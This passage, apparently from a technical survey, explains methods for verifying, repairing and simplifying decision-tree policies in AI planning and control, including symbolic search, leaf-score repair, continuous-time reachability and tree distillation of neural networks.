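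Another test used Turtlebot, a small robot with distance sensors. Earlier work had checked only whether the robot would drive forward when directly in front of an obstacle. Jain and colleagues checked whether a robot that starts *K* steps away ever hits the obstacle. Their model replaces the nonlinear behaviour of the sensors with a wider range of possible readings. A proof of safety in this model also holds for the exact sensor behaviour, but a violation may be a false alarm.

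### Symbolic search with decision diagrams

Schubert and Höller represent sets of states exactly, using binary decision diagrams over the bits of each variable, instead of grouping states by predicates. A variable *x* that ranges from 0 to 7 needs three bits, *b*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₀. The set "*x* ≤ 2" is then ¬*b*₂ ∧ ¬(*b*₁ ∧ *b*₀), and the value 7 is *b*₂ ∧ *b*₁ ∧ *b*₀. A second copy of the bits represents the next state. A standard operation on the diagrams takes a set of states and a transition relation and computes all the successors at once.

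The search works as follows:

1. Start with the set of initial states.
2. If the set contains an unsafe state, report the policy as unsafe.
3. Remove the goal states, because runs that have reached a goal no longer matter.
4. For each action, take the states where the policy picks that action and compute their successors.
5. Add the successors to the reached states. If none of them are new, report the policy as safe. Otherwise, return to step 2.

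In the example, the reached set grows from {0} to {0, 2}, then {0, 2, 4}, then {0, 2, 3, 4}, where it stops growing. The paper's printed pseudocode omits the accumulation in step 5 and stops only when two successive sets of successors are equal. On this example, it would cycle through {2}, {4} and {3} forever, so an implementation has to keep the accumulated set.

Step 4 requires the region of each action, meaning the set of states where the policy picks it. One way to build these regions is to go down the trees one test at a time, tracking the current box. When the program has reached a leaf in every tree, it adds the leaves' scores. In Schubert and Höller's illustration, three leaves give two actions the scores (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5). The total is (12, 14), so the second action wins, and the program adds the box to that action's region. The finished region is the OR of its boxes.

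As in Murtovi's search, the program can stop early when the remaining trees cannot change the winner. In another of Schubert and Höller's illustrations, one action leads by 13 with two trees left. Its rival can gain at most 7 from one tree and 5 from the other, or 12 in total, so the leading action wins throughout the current box.

Another method adds the trees' scores in an algebraic decision diagram, much as Forest GUMP adds votes, and then replaces each total with the winning action. Both methods can spend most of their time on states the policy never reaches. Schubert and Höller found that computing the regions for the whole state space usually took longer than the search, often by orders of magnitude.

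Their third variant therefore recomputes the regions at each step of the search, for the current states only. The diagrams can then return any answer for other states, which makes them smaller. At the start of the example, the only current state is 0, where the policy adds 2, so the diagram needs no test.

The table shows some of the results, in seconds, on the problems Jain and colleagues had used. A dash means the method exceeded 12 hours or 4 GB of memory. The column for regions computed in advance gives the fastest of eight configurations.

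| Problem | Ensemble | Regions in advance | Regions on reached states | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 20 boosted trees, depth 8 | – | 138 | 3,153 |
| 6 blocks | forest of 10, depth 10 | 430 | 12 | 2,118 |
| 8 blocks | 30 boosted trees, depth 8 | – | 1,459 | 12,140 |
| 8 blocks | forest of 30, depth 15 | 4,339 | – | – |
| Transport | 10 boosted trees, depth 4 | 3 | 2 | 1,075 |
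| Transport | forest of 20, depth 15 | 3,472 | – | – |
| Beluga, largest version | forest of 20, depth 6 | – | 4 | 26 |

Computing regions only on reached states solved 27 of the 30 problems, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction. Its main advantage is therefore speed on the larger problems. It failed on two forests of depth 15 that the box method handled, so it does not fully replace that method. No method solved the problem for one eight-block policy, although the search proved that the policy has no unsafe run of up to 28 steps.

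### Repairing an unsafe policy

When verification finds an unsafe run, the action to change may come earlier than the last one before the failure. For example, a car may already be going too fast to stop by the time it takes its last action before a crash. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) defines a fault as an action that can lead from a state where some policy guarantees safety to a state where no policy does. In the example with threshold 5, the fault is adding 2 at *x* = 5, because subtracting 1 there would have kept the system away from 7.

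Their debugging loop has four stages:

1. Run the policy many times, steering uncertain outcomes towards failure, to find unsafe runs.
2. Find the faults on those runs.
3. Change the policy so that it picks a different action in each faulty state, and return to stage 1.
4. When no new faults appear, try to verify the policy. If the verifier finds an unsafe run, return to stage 2.

The repair in stage 3 keeps the trees' split conditions and changes the scores at their leaves. A mixed-integer solver finds the smallest total change that makes another action score higher than the faulty one in every faulty state. If two states reach the same leaves but need different actions, no leaf scores can satisfy both, so the method adds a tree that separates them.

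Changing a leaf affects every state that reaches it. The threshold-5 tree has only one leaf for values up to 5, so repairing the fault at 5 makes the policy subtract 1 everywhere. Then *x* never reaches 7, but it falls forever. Ensembles have many more combinations of leaves, which makes such broad side effects less likely.

Cascioli and colleagues started with ensembles of 20 boosted trees. The table gives the share of tested start states from which the policy was unsafe and the share of runs that reached the goal. Numbers in brackets identify the version of a problem.

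| Problem | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Goal before | Goal after | Verified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga (5) | 100% | 0% | 69.4% | 100% | yes |
| One-way deliveries (30, 20) | 100% | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% | no |
| Two-way deliveries on ice (15, 10) | 100% | 0% | 17.2% | 13.8% | yes |
| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | 1.1% | 0% | 92.0% | 77.7% | yes |
| 8 blocks, with costs | 1.3% | 0% | 91.8% | 37.3% | no |
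| Transport | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | no |

The verifiers proved six repaired policies safe. For many of the others, verification ran out of time or memory. The repairs also prevented faults that the loop had not found. On the one-way deliveries, the policy was unsafe from 1.2% of start states after the leaf repair, compared with 95.3% after a simpler repair that changed the policy only in the known faulty states.

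Repaired policies reached the goal less often in block stacking, where they began to go round in circles, and on the icy two-way deliveries, although Cascioli and colleagues name block stacking as the only such case. The transport policy never reached its goal before or after the repair, which illustrates that a policy can be safe without completing its task.

### Continuous time

The methods so far check the system at separate steps, but a physical system keeps moving between them. Suppose the tree in the first example sets a speed once per second, either +2 or −1 units per second. At whole seconds, *x* is always 0, 2, 3 or 4, but it passes through 1 after half a second, which a check at whole seconds misses.

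In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), Schilling, Lukina and colleagues present the first algorithm that verifies such systems directly. They also prove that, without a time limit, no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a tree-controlled system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. This problem is undecidable even if each action sets a constant speed.

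A small tree can be this hard to analyse because its variables can store unlimited information. One variable can hold the current line of a computer program, and two others can be counters. The tree tests which line is current and whether a counter is zero, and its actions add or subtract constants. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so predicting whether the system ever reaches a given state would solve the halting problem. The planning problems above are decidable when their variables have finite ranges, because a search through finitely many states must end.

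With a time limit and the same simple dynamics, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, although the time may grow exponentially. For nonlinear dynamics, reachability is undecidable even without a policy, so practical tools compute an enclosure, a set that contains all reachable states and possibly others.

Schilling and colleagues compute the enclosure one control period at a time. The algorithm sends the current set of states down the tree. If a split condition divides the set, the algorithm cuts it in two and follows both parts. For each part and its action, it encloses all states the system can reach during the period, using polynomials with an error interval. It then repeats this from the enclosure at the end of the period.

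The one-variable example, again in separate steps, shows the splitting. If the real number *x* starts anywhere between 0 and 1, adding 2 gives the interval from 2 to 3. The split condition separates 2, which moves to 4, from the rest of the interval, which moves to values above 1 and up to 2. After two more steps, the set is again the interval from 2 to 3. No new states can appear after that, so the analysis proves *x* ≤ 4 for all time. The algorithm makes a similar check, which can sometimes extend a time-limited proof to unlimited time.

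The paper proves that a tree with five nodes balances a pole on a moving cart forever. It also proves that a quadrotor drone controlled by a larger tree, with 177 nodes, stays within a safety corridor and reaches the end. The paper gives both 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes as the time for the drone proof. For an earlier neural-network controller of the same drone, the verifier had to divide the initial states into 16 parts and took 10 to 59 minutes for each.

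Each split can double the work. In the worst case, a tree with ten leaves produces 10³⁰ sets after 30 control periods. The number of splits during the run therefore matters more than the size of the tree. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a harder version of the cart problem, in which the pole starts out hanging down.

### Trees that stand in for neural networks

The quadrotor tree, like the policies of Jain and colleagues, came from distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate a neural network. The proof is about the tree, so it covers the policy in use only if the tree replaces the network.

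Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, take the second route. Their networks control teams of drones that send one another messages while searching for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. For each drone, they trained a tree on 100,000 of the network's decisions. With five drones, the trees had about 1,800 internal nodes each and agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out decisions.

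They then translated the trees for PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probabilities of events. Every split condition had to refer to the model's whole-number variables. For example, "distance ≤ 3.5" became "squared distance ≤ 12". The two conditions are equivalent because 3.5² is 12.25 and squared distances on the grid are whole numbers.

The model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The model missed the other two requirements because the drones captured all three targets only 43.8% of the time, below the required 50%, and did not divide up their roles clearly enough.

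Agreement on 97.9% of decisions guarantees little about a whole run. A run has up to 200 steps, and in the worst case any disagreement can cause a collision, so Farooq and Iqbal bound the network's collision probability by 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, which is about 4.2. They acknowledge that this bound is vacuous, since a probability is never above 1. The formula would prove a limit of 1% only if the disagreement rate were at most 0.0035%.

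The result for the trees is also partly an estimate. PRISM could not handle all the drones at once, so Farooq and Iqbal checked them in pairs and added up the collision probabilities. They modelled the other drones using statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. For seven drones, they estimate a total of 0.41%, with a possible error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. Adding this error gives 2.09%, above the 1% limit, although they write that the total stays well below it.

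The best evidence about the networks comes from running them. They collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, and the safety figures that Farooq and Iqbal compared differed between the networks and the trees by at most 0.6 percentage points. This evidence is reassuring for the tested conditions, but it is statistical, and obtaining it did not require the trees.

In the Turtlebot experiments of Jain and colleagues, one neural teacher was unsafe, but the tree ensembles trained to imitate it were safe because they turned at the last step instead of driving into the wall. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. A proof about this teacher would not have carried over to the ensembles.

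An exact conversion closes this gap. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, *s*), where *s* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Once it is known which units have a positive *s*, the network's output is a linear function of its input. A tree can therefore test whether each unit's *s* is positive, layer by layer, and then compare the scores of the actions. For example, a network that subtracts 1 when max(0, *x* − 2) is positive and otherwise adds 2 is equivalent to a tree that tests "*x* ≤ 2", adds 2 if it is true and subtracts 1 if it is false.

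The tree can be very large. A network with 64 such units has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns of test results, or about 10¹⁹, although many may be impossible. The tests also combine several features, so the tree does not divide the inputs into boxes, and the faster methods for ordinary trees no longer apply. Another exact method is to run the network on every state that the search reaches and record its action. Farooq and Iqbal note that existing tools do this only for single agents.

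### Storing computed strategies as trees

A probabilistic model checker can also find a policy that maximizes the chance of reaching a goal in a Markov decision process, a system with known probabilities. The result is a table with one action per state, often with many thousands of rows. The tool dtControl converts such tables into decision trees that people can read. The conversion is exact, so a guarantee for the table also holds for the tree.

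Exact trees can still be very large, so *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) allows policies whose value from the initial state, such as the probability of success, is within ε of the best possible. In its example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. The exact tree from the previous version has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that cannot affect the result, such as those in states the robot never reaches, reduces it to 21. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough. The resulting tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down.

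The tool builds a tree from the decisions that matter, simplifies it and uses the model checker Storm to calculate its value. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool tries again with less simplification. This check is necessary because some simplifications, such as pruning the tree, can cause a loss greater than ε. Earlier, when the tool lists the actions that the tree may use in each state, it includes only optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal. Without this restriction, a tree could choose an optimal action in every state and still never reach the goal. Suppose that two states each have one action that leads to the goal and another that leads to the other state. Moving to the other state is safe if the tree then chooses the action that leads to the goal, but if it chooses to move in both states, the system goes back and forth forever.

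Kinská and colleagues tested 38 problems and kept the smallest tree from 12 configurations for each. With no loss allowed, 15 of the trees had at most 15 nodes. With ε = 0.01, 30 did, and 18 of those had a single node. One of the single-node trees was for a protocol that shares a resource among five processes. The previous version had produced 171,373 nodes for this protocol, but one is enough because nearly all the choices make no difference to the result.

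A loss of 0.01 can be large when failures are rare. If the best policy fails with probability 0.0001, a tree with ε = 0.01 may fail about 100 times as often. The guarantee also holds only from the chosen initial state. In states where the tree's action is unavailable, the policy picks an available action at random, which may not be acceptable in a real machine.

Some policies need memory because the system cannot observe its full state. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mouse in a maze that sees only the walls around it. Several places look the same, so the right move depends on where the mouse has been. Its policy has two memory states. In the first, the mouse goes up to the top corridor and then left until it reaches a place it can recognise. It then switches to the second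 and goes to the target.

Such a policy normally consists of two tables for each memory state, one for actions and one for switching memory states. Azeem and colleagues convert both into decision trees without changing the policy. On one set of benchmarks, the tables for switching had on average 13.5 times as many rows as the trees had nodes, and the tables for actions had 1.7 times as many. In the maze, no tree tests whether the mouse can go up, so the policy doesn't depend on that observation. This is hard to see from the tables.
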